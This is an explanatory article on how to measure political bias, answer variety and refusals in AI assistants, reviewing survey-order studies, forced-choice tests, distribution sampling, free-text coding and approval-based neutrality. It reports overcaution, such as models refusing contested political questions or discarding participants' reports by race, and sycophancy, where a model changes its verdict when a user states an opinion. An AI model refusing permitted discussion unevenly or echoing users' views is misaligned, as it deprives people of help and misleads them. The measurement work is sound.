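Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which covers topics such as sex, income and health insurance. They shuffled the answers so that each one appeared under every letter. A model that responded only to the content would pick each letter equally often, but every model had a substantial bias towards the letter A.

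Survey researchers usually correct for the effect of answer order by averaging over all the orders. After this averaging, the base models' normalised entropy was close to 1 on every question, even on whether a person had given birth in the past year, to which most people answer no. The post-trained models' entropy varied more from question to question, but their answers were still nearer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4 did best, with answers nearer to the census on only 6 of the 25 questions.

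This makes a base model a poor standard for how varied an assistant's answers should be. A base model that spreads its answers evenly over every question hasn't captured any real disagreement. The base models in *Emulate or Estimate?* also scored about the same as an even spread, though they answered in free text. The narrowing after post-training is still real, since the post-trained models in that paper ended up much further from the public, but some of the variety they lost was probably noise.

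Averaging over orders can also create variety that isn't there. Take a hypothetical assistant that always picks A on the car question. In any single order its entropy is zero, and if yes comes first it looks like a firm supporter of the ban. Across all six orders each answer gets a third of the total, so the entropy is 1.58 bits, the maximum, and the assistant looks perfectly open-minded. A tester can catch this by computing

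spread due to order = entropy of all orders pooled − average entropy within each order

For the assistant that always picks A, the result is 1.58 − 0 = 1.58, so all of the spread is due to order. For an assistant that says yes 97% of the time in every order, the result is 0.22 − 0.22 = 0, so none of the spread is due to order.

Later studies have also found order effects, though not always in the same direction. *QSTN* (2025) reports that all nine models in an earlier test favoured an option more when it came last. Llama 3.1 8B picked one option more than 20 times as often when it was listed last as when it was listed first. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale moved the average answer by about a fifth of the scale's range, again towards the later options.

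Larger models seem to give more stable answers. According to *QSTN*, every model's answers were somewhat unstable when testers changed the options or the wording, but Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro were steadier than smaller models. Neither is a leading model today, so a tester should still check the effect of order on the assistant being tested, which takes little effort.

Part of the problem comes from reading a model's answer from its first token. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of getting survey answers from ten open models, using 32 million simulated responses. It measured how well the answers agreed when the options changed order or lost their letters, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For the largest models, first-token probabilities scored 0.27, while having the model write out one of the permitted answers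 scored 0.74 and sorting its free-form replies into the options scored 0.76. *Look at the Text* (2024) also found less selection bias in models' written answers than in their first tokens.

### Forced choices and free answers

The Political Compass Test asks people whether they agree or disagree with 62 propositions, with no neutral option. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found 12 studies that had given the test to language models. Ten of those studies used prompts meant to make the model pick an option. When the researchers tested ten models without that pressure, four of them, including three versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, never gave a valid answer, and the most compliant model gave one only 76% of the time.

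The researchers read 100 of the invalid replies and found that 95 disclaimed any ability to hold an opinion, 63 argued both sides, 22 argued one side and only 6 refused to answer. In the hypothetical car example, much of the 80% could therefore be balanced answers, and a tester can't determine how much from the option letters alone.

Forcing a choice can also change which side the model takes. Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to write texts such as opinion pieces and blog posts about the same propositions, and told them to take a clear stance. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing in the multiple-choice test to mostly disagreeing in free text on 19 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model switched in the opposite direction on any proposition, which suggests that the multiple-choice format encouraged agreement.

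Wording had a large effect too. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 propositions across ten nearly identical phrasings of the multiple-choice question, such as asking for its "view" or its "thoughts", and on 13 in free text. Free-form questions were more realistic and produced somewhat more stable answers, but they didn't reveal a fixed set of opinions.

Those were early models, and it is unclear how far the result applies to later ones. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) found that rewording sometimes flipped the votes of small models, while larger ones such as GPT-4o mini stayed highly stable. *GYROval* (2026) reviews the work on forced choice and finds no agreement on the direction of the distortion. In some studies forced choice weakens a model's apparent leanings, in others removing it strengthens them, and one study found fairly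 consistent answers in both formats. A tester therefore can't correct for forced choice with a standard adjustment and has to run both formats on the assistant being tested.

Forced choice remains common because it is convenient. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the Political Compass Test in its fixed format and reasonably presents the results as evidence of positions on that test, not of unconstrained political reasoning. On the car question, a forced-choice score of 97% shows which option the assistant picks when it has to pick one, and ordinary users rarely force it to choose.

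*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on moral questions, and one of its checks works for any yes/no question. It asked whether an action was wrong and, separately, whether it was acceptable. A consistent model answers yes to exactly one of these, so the two probabilities of yes should add up to 1, and any excess measures a bias towards the word "yes". For the car ban, the second question could be whether the city should keep allowing private cars in its centre. If a hypothetical assistant answered yes to the first question 90% of the time and to the second 60% of the time, the excess would be 0.5, and its 90% support for the ban would mean very little.

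### A control test with no politics in it

A model might also give narrow answers about politics because it gives narrow answers about everything. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee tested this with tasks that involve no opinions and have a known correct spread of answers. They made 200 separate calls to OpenAI's GPT-4o for each task. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78% of calls. When they ruled out 42, it returned 37 in 52% of calls.

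They then told the model to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%. It answered A all 200 times. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B all 200 times. The model evidently used the instruction only to pick the likelier answer. Raising the temperature setting, which flattens a model's probabilities, would not have fixed this. The gap between the probabilities of A and B was so large that producing a 70/30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI allows at most 2.

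One of their tasks happens to match the car question. Asked to choose among three options with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, GPT-4o chose them 98%, 2% and 1% of the time (figures are rounded), a distance of 0.48 from the target. The hypothetical assistant chooses its three options 97%, 2% and 1% of the time, a distance of 0.47 from a public that divides 50/30/20. So a model can produce nearly the same score without any policy on cars or bias against drivers.

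Post-training makes the failure worse. On five tasks of this kind, the average distance from the target rose from 0.19 to 0.34 between the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. The distance grew at each stage for OLMo-2 7B, whose developer has released every intermediate version.

| OLMo-2 7B after | Average distance from the target |
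|---|---|
| Training to continue text (base model) | 0.236 |
| Training on example answers | 0.321 |
| Training on preferences between pairs of answers | 0.411 |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | 0.442 |

The one-word answers in Parikh's study changed most during training on examples and little afterwards. Here, training on preferences added about as much as training on examples did, so it is too early to blame a single stage.

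Two further experiments make it more likely that post-training is the cause. A version of Qwen2.5 with much more training, but not on instructions, scored 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203, so more training doesn't by itself worsen the score. Jang and colleagues also took the difference between the weights of Qwen2.5's base and post-trained versions and added it to the base model in steps, keeping the prompt the same. The distance rose from 0.198 with none of the difference to 0.459 with all of it, and to 0.519 with 1.25 times the difference. Different prompts can't explain this rise, though they could have affected the main comparison, in which the base models saw three worked examples and the post-trained models saw none.

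GPT-4o could closely reproduce the distributions, but not when it was asked for one answer at a time. Eight prompts of that kind all failed, including one that walked the model through a sampling procedure. When the researchers asked for a list of 20 answers, or for the probabilities themselves, the average distance fell to 0.03.

Asking the model to describe the distribution of answers also worked better than sampling for real opinions. On 100 OpinionQA questions, the researchers had GPT-4o answer as 100 different personas and pooled the answers, which were at a distance of 0.46 from the survey results. In this test, 57% of the persona–question pairs they repeated gave the same answer every time. Asking the model once for the public's answer distribution reduced the distance to 0.22. Matching the personas to the people who had answered each question made no significant difference. Even on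 the 25 questions where the model's description was least accurate, its distance was 0.34, compared with 0.49 for sampling.

So at least some of the collapse is unrelated to how a developer wants its assistant to handle politics. A model that collapses to one answer can also still estimate roughly how opinion divides. Neither finding rules out a developer's policy on politics or a lost view in a particular assistant, since either could add to a general inability to vary answers.

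A tester can compare the results of the two kinds of task. If a hypothetical assistant can produce a 50/30/20 split between meaningless letters but says yes to the car ban 97% of the time, something about the topic is narrowing its answers. If it does equally badly on both tasks, the car result is not evidence of political design or bias.

Shuffling the options and varying the wording can recover some of the hidden variety. When Jang and colleagues did this from call to call, the distance from the survey results fell from 0.46 to 0.36. Shuffling can create false variety, as the assistant that always picks A shows, but some of the gain here was real, because the gaps between Democratic and Republican personas also moved closer to those in the survey, with the correlation rising from 0.57 to 0.68. Changing only spaces, punctuation and opening words had very little effect.

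The detailed results come mainly from GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and from open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers repeated some of the non-political tasks on five larger or newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the number 47 in all 200 calls, while GPT-5.4 gave 59 different numbers, and its most common answer, 73, made up only 11% of the total. Gemini 3 Flash came within 0.055 of a fair coin. The five models missed the target by more than 0.20 in 21 of 25 sampling tests, yet all could write out a list with almost exactly the right proportions. The failure is widespread, but its size varies so much that nobody should assume it for an untested assistant. The OpinionQA part of the study also excluded replies that the researchers couldn't match to an option, so any refusals would have been left out there too.

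### Should one assistant vary its answers at all?

Calling this a failure assumes that a model's answers should vary. They clearly should when the model is simulating a public, but this is much less obvious when it is an assistant giving its own views.

The argument for a stable answer is that advice shouldn't depend on luck. If two residents ask whether the city should ban cars, and by chance one hears yes and the other no, neither has received useful advice. A person who gave different answers on Monday and Tuesday would seem confused rather than broad-minded. Röttger and colleagues add that post-training is supposed to give a model default positions, and that measuring its opinions makes sense only because such defaults exist. The models they tested expressed the same opinion under every phrasing on some propositions, but their answers on others were closer to random.

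The argument for variation starts from scale, because an assistant that always says yes pushes millions of people the same way, far more than any one person could. Ahnert and colleagues make a related point about simulated respondents. Reordering the options shouldn't change an answer, but perfect agreement could also be a bad sign, because a short description of a person doesn't settle what that person thinks.

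The argument from scale is a good objection to always saying yes, but it doesn't justify saying no to a random fifth of users. A single reply can include all three positions and roughly how many people hold each, so every user sees the variety without answers having to vary at random. An assistant answering in its own voice should therefore be judged on the content of its answer, and zero entropy between calls isn't a fault in itself. But when a user asks it to simulate a hundred voters or draw from a 70/30 split, giving the same answer every time is an error. Santurkar and colleagues had already warned that a perfect match with the US public might not be desirable, and offered their dataset as a probe rather than a target for developers to optimise.

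A model can also give the same answer to identical prompts but different answers to different users. Huang and Zhang drew 21 answers to each of 240 moral questions and found that all 21 agreed on 175 to 223 of the questions, depending on the model. Yet when a user stated the opposite opinion once, fairly confidently, on questions where the answers from Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had been unanimous, the model changed its verdict 17.5 percentage points more often than it did without that statement. Neither argument supports this kind of variation, since it mostly repeats users' own opinions to them.

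### A measuring protocol

The following procedure uses the hypothetical car question, but it works for any survey question.

1. Write the question in several wordings, including one that asks the reverse, and put the three options in all six orders. Add a free-form version without options.
2. Ask each version many times in fresh conversations, using the settings that ordinary users get, and keep the full replies. As Huang and Zhang point out, 21 identical answers are still compatible with a minority answer that turns up 13% of the time. Ruling out anything above 1% with the same 95% confidence takes about 300 calls.
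3. If the company releases token probabilities, record how much probability falls outside the option letters before rescaling anything.
4. Report how often the assistant declines, separately for each wording and each side of the question, and then report how its remaining answers divide. Check a sample by hand, because automatic searches miss refusals.
5. Calculate the entropy within each order and for all orders pooled. If the pooled figure is much higher, the order of the options is producing the variety.
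6. Run the control: ask the same assistant, the same number of times, to choose between meaningless labels with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%.
7. Ask the assistant in a single call what share of the public would choose each option, and compare its estimate with the real survey.
8. If a base version is available, give it the same questions, and compare both versions with an even spread as well as with the public.

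## Sorting free-form replies into refusals, balanced answers and one-sided answers

To find out what users get from an assistant, a tester has to read its free-form replies. Suppose a tester asks the hypothetical assistant 100 times whether a city should ban private cars from its centre, without listing answer options. In 70 replies it sets out more than one position and endorses none, in 20 it refuses, and in 10 it argues for the ban.

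The same assistant said yes in 97% of its forced-choice answers. Both results can be true, because it takes a side in only one in ten conversational replies. Most of its narrowness therefore comes from balanced answers, which a policy of neutrality would produce. The 20 refusals fit such a policy less well, since OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to discuss contested questions. The ten one-sided replies all favour the ban, which also looks like a departure from neutrality, but the sample is small. An assistant that opposed the ban in a quarter of its one-sided replies would still favour it in all ten about 6% of the time.

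### How to code the replies

The prompts should resemble real requests. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) crossed 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, letters and social media captions. Most of the proposals came from online voting guides for the 2026 Swedish election, and the tasks came from a collection based on real user requests. The researchers argue that voters often ask a chatbot to do something for them and rarely ask for its position.

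Wording matters for free-form replies too. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write passages for, against and neutrally about 14 topics in 16 languages, and placed each neutral passage on a line between the model's own two sides. About 88% of the variation in the neutral passages' positions was between passages by the same model, on the same topic and in the same language. This variation came from differences in the prompts and remained when the researchers turned off random sampling. A hundred replies to a single wording would miss nearly all of it, so it is better to spread them over many wordings.

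Each reply then gets one code.

| Code | What the reply does | Hypothetical car question, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Doesn't do what the user asked and offers no arguments | 20 |
| Declined opinion | Says only that it has no view, or won't share one | 0 |
| Balanced | Sets out more than one position and endorses none | 70 |
| One-sided, for the ban | Argues for a full ban | 10 |
| One-sided, for exemptions | Argues for a ban with exemptions | 0 |
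| One-sided, against the ban | Argues against any ban | 0 |

Declined opinions need their own row because an assistant that withholds its opinion but still discusses the subject is following OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies. A reply that disclaims any opinion and then gives the arguments belongs under "balanced". Bruinsma and colleagues also separate replies that argue only one side from replies that argue one side with a caveat. Without that distinction, a reply that advocates one side could be counted as balanced because of a single sentence about what opponents think.

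Researchers draw these lines in different places, so their refusal rates aren't comparable. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which independently reviews Meta's content decisions, counted a reply as a refusal if it gave both sides about equally when asked for a yes or no. Under that rule, the hypothetical assistant has a refusal rate of 90%. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) searched each reply for a choice between two positions and put everything else under "Other", which would also give a rate of 90%. Bruinsma and colleagues' scheme would give 20%.

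One person can read 100 replies, but large studies use another model as the judge, whose labels people need to check. The Oversight Board checked its judge thoroughly. Its staff labelled 1,090 replies to work out the criteria. Two reviewers then independently labelled each of 390 new replies without seeing the judge's labels, and the judge matched the final human label 97% of the time. But it marked 5 of the 184 replies that had complied (2.7%) as refusals. At that rate, it would mark nearly 3% of replies as refusals for an assistant that never refuses. It could easily detect the hypothetical assistant's 20%, but it couldn't distinguish an assistant that refuses 1% of requests from one that refuses 2%.

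### The case that balance replaces variety

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) provided the first strong evidence for a benign interpretation of narrow answers. A base model may give a different argument each time someone asks it the same question, while an assistant may put all of those arguments into a single reply.

For the hypothetical car question, a base model's five replies might be three for the ban, one for exemptions and one against, which gives an entropy of 1.37 bits. If an assistant sets out all three positions in each of its five replies, the entropy is zero, even though no position has been lost. A user who asks only once is better off with the assistant.

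Lake and colleagues tested this on the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, using 434 short questions on controversial topics. They drew five replies to each question from the base model and five from the post-trained chat model, and had GPT-4 sort them into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most of the base model's replies said yes or no, while most of the chat model's gave both perspectives. The chat model was also much more consistent from one reply to the next. Its replies averaged 412 words, compared with 37 for the base model, and the share of words that two replies to the same question had in common was 0.36, compared with 0.17.

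Lake and colleagues then checked whether the chat model had left anything out. For 50 open-ended questions, such as who the greatest woman in history is, GPT-4 rated how much of the base model's reply the chat model's reply covered, and how helpful the base model's reply was. When the base model's reply contained something the chat model's lacked, it tended to be unhelpful. They concluded that post-training mostly filters out poor material and combines the rest. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt also made the base model more likely to give both sides, without any change to its weights, so this behaviour doesn't depend on post-training.

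This is good evidence that lower variety between replies can be harmless, but much weaker evidence that no views disappeared. GPT-4, itself a post-trained model, judged which replies were helpful and may have marked down blunt statements of unpopular opinions, in which case losing those opinions would count as quality control. Five replies are too few to reveal rare views. If the base model expresses a view 5% of the time, there is only a 23% chance that at least one of the five replies contains it. The coverage ratings came mostly from requests for suggestions and advice, not from the 434 controversial questions. The code "both" covers only two positions, so a reply about the car ban that never mentioned exemptions would still receive it.

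### How often current assistants take a side

Later audits suggest that Lake and colleagues' description fits some assistants but not others. Bruinsma and colleagues collected 146,350 usable Swedish replies from six models in the summer of 2026. For each model, the table shows the number of proposals, out of 107, on which at least half of the replies to the neutral version of the prompts received the same code. The refusal rates cover all prompts.

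| Model | Neutral or balanced | Only in favour | No code reached half | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Chat Latest | 77 | 2 | 23 | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 27 | 37 | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31 | 21 | 55 | 0.9% |
| Mistral Large | 22 | 31 | 54 | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11 | 38 | 58 | 2.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 9 | 50 | 48 | 0.7% |

(On five further proposals, most of GPT's replies were in favour with some caveats.)

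OpenAI's model behaved much as Lake and colleagues would predict, while DeepSeek's and xAI's usually didn't. The label "only in favour" shouldn't be read as the model's opinion, though. One of the researchers' examples of a neutral prompt asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, so a model that argues for the euro is doing what the user asked. No model mainly opposed any of the 107 proposals, which also suggests that the wording of the prompts was steering the replies. Small differences between models mean little, because Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned the labels and the researchers hadn't finished checking them against human ones.

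The press release, Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), is harder to defend than the study. As Bruinsma and colleagues acknowledge, an average in the middle can come from balanced replies or from strong replies on both sides that cancel out. Asked about a third legal gender, Grok produced 12 replies in favour, 25 neutral ones, 37 against and 3 refusals. Of the 37 opposing replies, 20 didn't mention the other side. Users who got one of those didn't see a mild or balanced answer, even though Grok's average, −0.46 on a scale from −2 to 2, looks like mild opposition.

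A Washington Post test gave very different results for OpenAI's model. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, put more than two dozen political questions to several models and sorted the answers by hand. The model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning ones once. Google's Gemini gave both sides more than 90% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of cases and both sides in 57%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The Post also repeated every question five times and had a model sort those answers, and its sorting matched the reporter's in 98% of cases.

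The main objection is that the Post told every model to write no more than 30 words. Two sides of an argument barely fit into 30 words, and few users impose such a limit. Anthropic replied that the test doesn't reflect how most people use its products and that Claude normally has more room for context. OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce the results. In the Swedish audit, OpenAI's model had up to 1,024 tokens for each reply and was the most balanced of the six. This supports the objection only indirectly, because the questions and the language were also different, but it is enough to show that 80% is a poor estimate of how often ordinary users get a one-sided answer.

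Still, the 30-word limit doesn't fully explain the one-sided answers, because Gemini had the same limit and usually fitted both sides in. The limit also doesn't explain why, when OpenAI's model gave only one side, it was almost always the left-leaning one. The Post's test works rather like a forced-choice question, showing which arguments a model keeps when it has room for only one set. Some of the questions also divide left from right badly. For example, only Gemini offered an argument for conquest when asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources, but many conservatives would also leave that argument out.

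Triedman and Shmatikov found that Claude Opus 4's refusals depended on whether the prompt included arguments about the issue. They took 107 contested issues from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website and asked models to choose one of two positions on each. With no arguments in the prompt, Claude Opus 4 refused 83.3% of the time on gun control, 68.9% on sanctuary cities and 37.8% on abortion. The other models refused 0.2% of the time on average. When the researchers added arguments from the website to the prompt, Claude's refusals disappeared, even when both sides had the same number of arguments.

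So Claude Opus 4 was able to take a position on these issues. It refused most often on divisive political subjects, which fits the researchers' guess that Anthropic trained it not to share its political views. But the policy, if it was one, had an odd gap, because a user who supplies two arguments for gun control and two against hasn't given the model any better reason to take a side. The gap matters because an assistant with web search adds other people's arguments to its prompt before it answers. A tester should therefore run the same questions with search on and off.

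Balance can also fail in the tone of a reply. Amayuelas and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to compare 12,318 pairs of passages in which a model had argued for and against the same thing. It marked 14.5% of the pairs as uneven. In those pairs, the models treated the "for" side better 11.5 times as often as the "against" side, and all 11 models leaned that way. The "against" passages also contained more hedging in all 16 languages, by an average of 0.43 points on a five-point scale. Two other judge models gave different rates of uneven pairs, one of them below 3%, but found the same direction and the same worst topics. The researchers settled a sample of the judges' disagreements by hand, but they didn't test any of the three judges against independent human graders.

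The models had to argue for or against such things as medical services, democratic governance and defence operations, so "for" doesn't mean left-wing here. It is hard to write an honest case against medical services without some caveats, so part of the extra hedging may be accuracy. This may also explain some of the unevenness on climate change, one of the three most uneven topics. It is a less convincing explanation for the other two, immigration and gender policies, where people disagree largely because their values differ.

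The language of the prompt also affected where a model's neutral passages fell between its two sides. It accounted for about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model, so an audit in English can't show that an assistant is balanced in Thai.

### Whether refusals fall evenly

A refusal rate of 20% could mean that the hypothetical assistant refuses one in five requests from both supporters and opponents of the car ban, or that it refuses 40% of requests from opponents and none from supporters.

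The Oversight Board looked for this kind of difference between countries in March 2026, when it tested ten models from six companies. It asked them for protest flyers and satirical limericks about heads of state, named leaders, ruling institutions and governments. The requests covered five countries or territories that punish criticism of their leaders (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). The models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of requests about the permissive ones.

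| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The Oversight Board gives separate figures for Taiwan that contradict some of these, including the zero for Gemini 3 Flash, so the rates for single models deserve some caution. The overall gap is large enough to remain despite these discrepancies.

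GPT-5.2 refused often but evenly, which is consistent with a general reluctance to produce political material. Claude Sonnet 4's refusals depended on the target. It wrote all five requested flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, Mohammed bin Salman or the king of Thailand. When it refused to write one against Turkey's president, it cited a rule that "applies to any political figure, regardless of country", but its flyers against Trump show that it had no such rule. A model's explanation for a refusal is poor evidence of a policy, so a tester should compare what the model does for other targets.

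When the Board asked the same models for a yes-or-no opinion of a leader or government, they declined 41% of the time for both groups of countries. A tester who asked only for opinions would have found no problem with the refusals. The opinions themselves were less even-handed, with DeepSeek-R1 giving favourable answers about China's leadership 84% of the time and about Turkey's 2% of the time.

Regulation is an obvious possible cause of refusals by Chinese models. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required companies to keep generative AI from producing content that, for example, incites subversion or harms the nation's image. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, the four models from China refused 10% to 60% of the time, and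 the five others 0% to 2.8%. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so a general difference in quality can't explain the gap on political questions. Prompts in English produced fewer refusals than prompts in Chinese, but the country where a model was made mattered more than the language. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was a version released before the rules took effect.

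Pan and Xu say that their comparison doesn't prove that regulation caused the refusals. Some of the models also date from 2023. If regulation did cause the refusals, as Pan and Xu suggest, they are deliberate but not neutral, so a tester can't conclude that a refusal is fair just because the developer intended it.

Their study also found false and evasive replies that a count of refusals would miss. One Chinese model called Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons technology. Another reply described internet censorship as management "in accordance with the law" and left out the blocking of foreign websites. A judge that checks only for refusals or for the side taken could easily pass both. On topics with established facts, the coding scheme needs a further code for replies that are false or that avoid the point.

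Refusals can be uneven across people as well as topics. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, used a game with two urns, one containing mostly red chips and the other mostly blue. A participant draws a chip and reports its colour, and the model has to rate the participant's reliability from 0 to 1. Reports were true 80% of the time, but the model wasn't told this. An answer of exactly 0.5 treats the report as carrying no information. The researchers changed only the description of the participant.

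The widest gap was in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at high reasoning effort. It threw away 46% of the reports from participants described as Black and 9% of those from participants described as white, often on the ground that it doesn't use race in its assessment. When it did assess a report, it trusted the Black participants slightly more, at 0.85 against 0.81. The average trust for each group is

average trust = share assessed × trust when assessed + share thrown away × 0.5

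This gives 0.54 × 0.85 + 0.46 × 0.5 = 0.69 for Black participants and 0.91 × 0.81 + 0.09 × 0.5 = 0.78 for white participants. An auditor who dropped the declined cases would see only 0.85 and 0.81 and conclude that the model slightly favoured Black participants.

Other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 5 never discarded a report in 1,320 sessions, and GPT-5.6 Terra at low effort discarded more reports from white participants than from Black participants. The problem was also hard to fix with instructions. When Arnold and colleagues warned Luna, at low effort, that reports aren't always accurate, the discard rate rose from 34% to 72% for Black participants and from 13% to 37% for white participants.

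Guessing the colour of chips is very different from discussing politics, so the same percentages may not apply to opinions, but the mechanism is worth testing for. Suppose the hypothetical assistant summarises residents' comments on the car ban for the city council and, as a precaution, leaves out comments whose writers mention their race. Each decision would look impartial, but the council would hear less from the residents the rule was meant to protect.

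### When a safety reason could explain the difference

Uneven refusals count against a claim of neutrality when the requests differ only in the side they take and carry the same risk. If the hypothetical assistant refuses to write 5 of 100 flyers for the car ban and 35 of 100 against it, no safety concern explains the gap. A smaller gap, such as 15 refusals on one side and 25 on the other out of 100 requests each, could be due to chance.

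Flyers against the king of Thailand carry a real risk, because Thai authorities enforce a law that punishes insults to the monarchy. Some of the Oversight Board's results fit a concern for users' safety. Nearly all the models that refused any requests refused flyers, which people would carry at a protest, more often than limericks. When models advised against protesting, "risk" appeared in their stated reasoning in 57% of cases for the restrictive countries and 12% for the permissive ones.

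Concern for users' safety explains other results poorly. A model meant to protect users could write the flyer and add a warning about the law, as a lawyer might. Some models also refused to write limericks, which are safe to write and read in most of the world. Even a safety rule adopted sincerely and with a neutral aim has a political effect, because it gives the least help to critics of the governments that punish criticism most.

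The Board warns that demonstrators in Brisbane, Australia, might get less help with a flyer about China or Saudi Arabia than with one about a freer country, although Australian law allows both. Its own prompts didn't test this, because they placed each protest in the country being criticised. A tester can do so by requesting the same flyer about Thailand's king for a march in Bangkok and for one in Brisbane. If the model refuses only the Bangkok request, it is responding to the danger of protesting there, but if it refuses both, it is restricting criticism of the king even where protesters are safe.

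## Checking whose views a balanced answer includes

In the hypothetical test of 100 conversational replies about the car ban, 70 counted as balanced. That label doesn't show which positions the replies included, and all 70 might have left out the ban with exemptions that 30% of people want.

A tester can check a balanced answer by asking people on each side whether they approve of it, or by listing the views people hold and counting how many the answer includes. Asking for approval is the better test of whether an intended balance works, but counting views is better at finding a group the developer overlooked.

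### Approval from both sides

Stray had earlier proposed judging neutrality by both sides' approval. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), Stray, Yang and colleagues turned this proposal into a formal standard, called maximum equal approval, and tested it on a large scale.

Take a question with two sides, and let s₁ and s₂ be the average approval that each side gives a reply. A reply is on the "Pareto frontier" if no other reply gets more approval from one side without getting less from the other. The standard is then

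maximum equal approval = the reply on the frontier with the smallest |s₁ − s₂|

The frontier matters because a reply can get equal approval from both groups by displeasing them equally. Suppose that a refusal to discuss the car ban scores 0.30 with both supporters and opponents, a two-sided reply scores 0.65 with both, and a reply that favours the ban scores 0.75 with supporters and 0.45 with opponents. The refusal has no gap, but it isn't on the frontier because both groups prefer the two-sided reply. The other two replies are on the frontier, and the two-sided one meets the standard because its gap is smaller (0 rather than 0.30).

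Stray and colleagues chose 20 US issues, such as abortion, gun control and school vouchers, that divide the public mainly over values. They adapted ten questions per issue from Reddit, ranging from strongly in favour to strongly against, for a total of 200 prompts. Five models each wrote a default reply to every prompt. For each prompt, GPT-5.4 also wrote a reply for each side and a balanced reply that gave both sides' cases paragraphs of equal length. The 1,600 replies were each roughly 150 words or fewer.

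The 7,434 US participants each stated their position on four issues and read one reply per issue. They then rated their agreement with seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response", on a five-point scale that the researchers converted to run from 0 to 1, with "agree" counting as 0.75. The scores are average ratings, not the share of people who approve.

| Reply | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues where it was on the frontier | Issues where it came closest to the standard |
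|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% | 60% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% | 15% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% | 15% |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% | 10% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% | 0% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% | 0% |
| GPT, conservative case only | 0.74 | 0.48 | 85% | 0% |
| GPT, liberal case only | 0.47 | 0.75 | 70% | 0% |

(The frontier here covers only the eight kinds of reply in the study, so a better reply may exist.)

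Grok's default replies show why a small gap between the two sides' ratings isn't enough. The two sides rated these replies almost equally, but on 19 of the 20 issues, one side rated another kind of reply higher and the other side rated it no lower.

Liberals liked GPT-5.4's default replies much more than conservatives did, but the two sides rated its balanced replies about equally. It can evidently write balanced replies, but it often doesn't unless someone asks. Conservatives also rated its conservative arguments about as highly as liberals rated its liberal ones, so on these issues it could still argue either side's case. Lack of space is a poor explanation for the lean in its default replies, which could be five times as long as those in the Washington Post's test.

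Deliberate balance also lowered approval only slightly. On average, each side rated the balanced reply about 0.06 lower than a reply that argued only that side's case. The drop was much larger on a few issues. Conservatives' approval on abortion fell 26% when the reply included the other side, and liberals' approval on moving police funding to social services fell 14%. These replies had the same even-handed format as the rest, and Stray and colleagues conclude that people objected to the other side being included. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin". Low approval from one side is therefore weak evidence that a reply is biased.

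High approval is also not good evidence that a reply is fair. Participants' agreement with "This AI response is fair" was on average no more than 2% lower for a balanced reply than for one that argued only their own side. People evidently find it easy to call a reply fair when it agrees with them, so the standard needs ratings from both sides.

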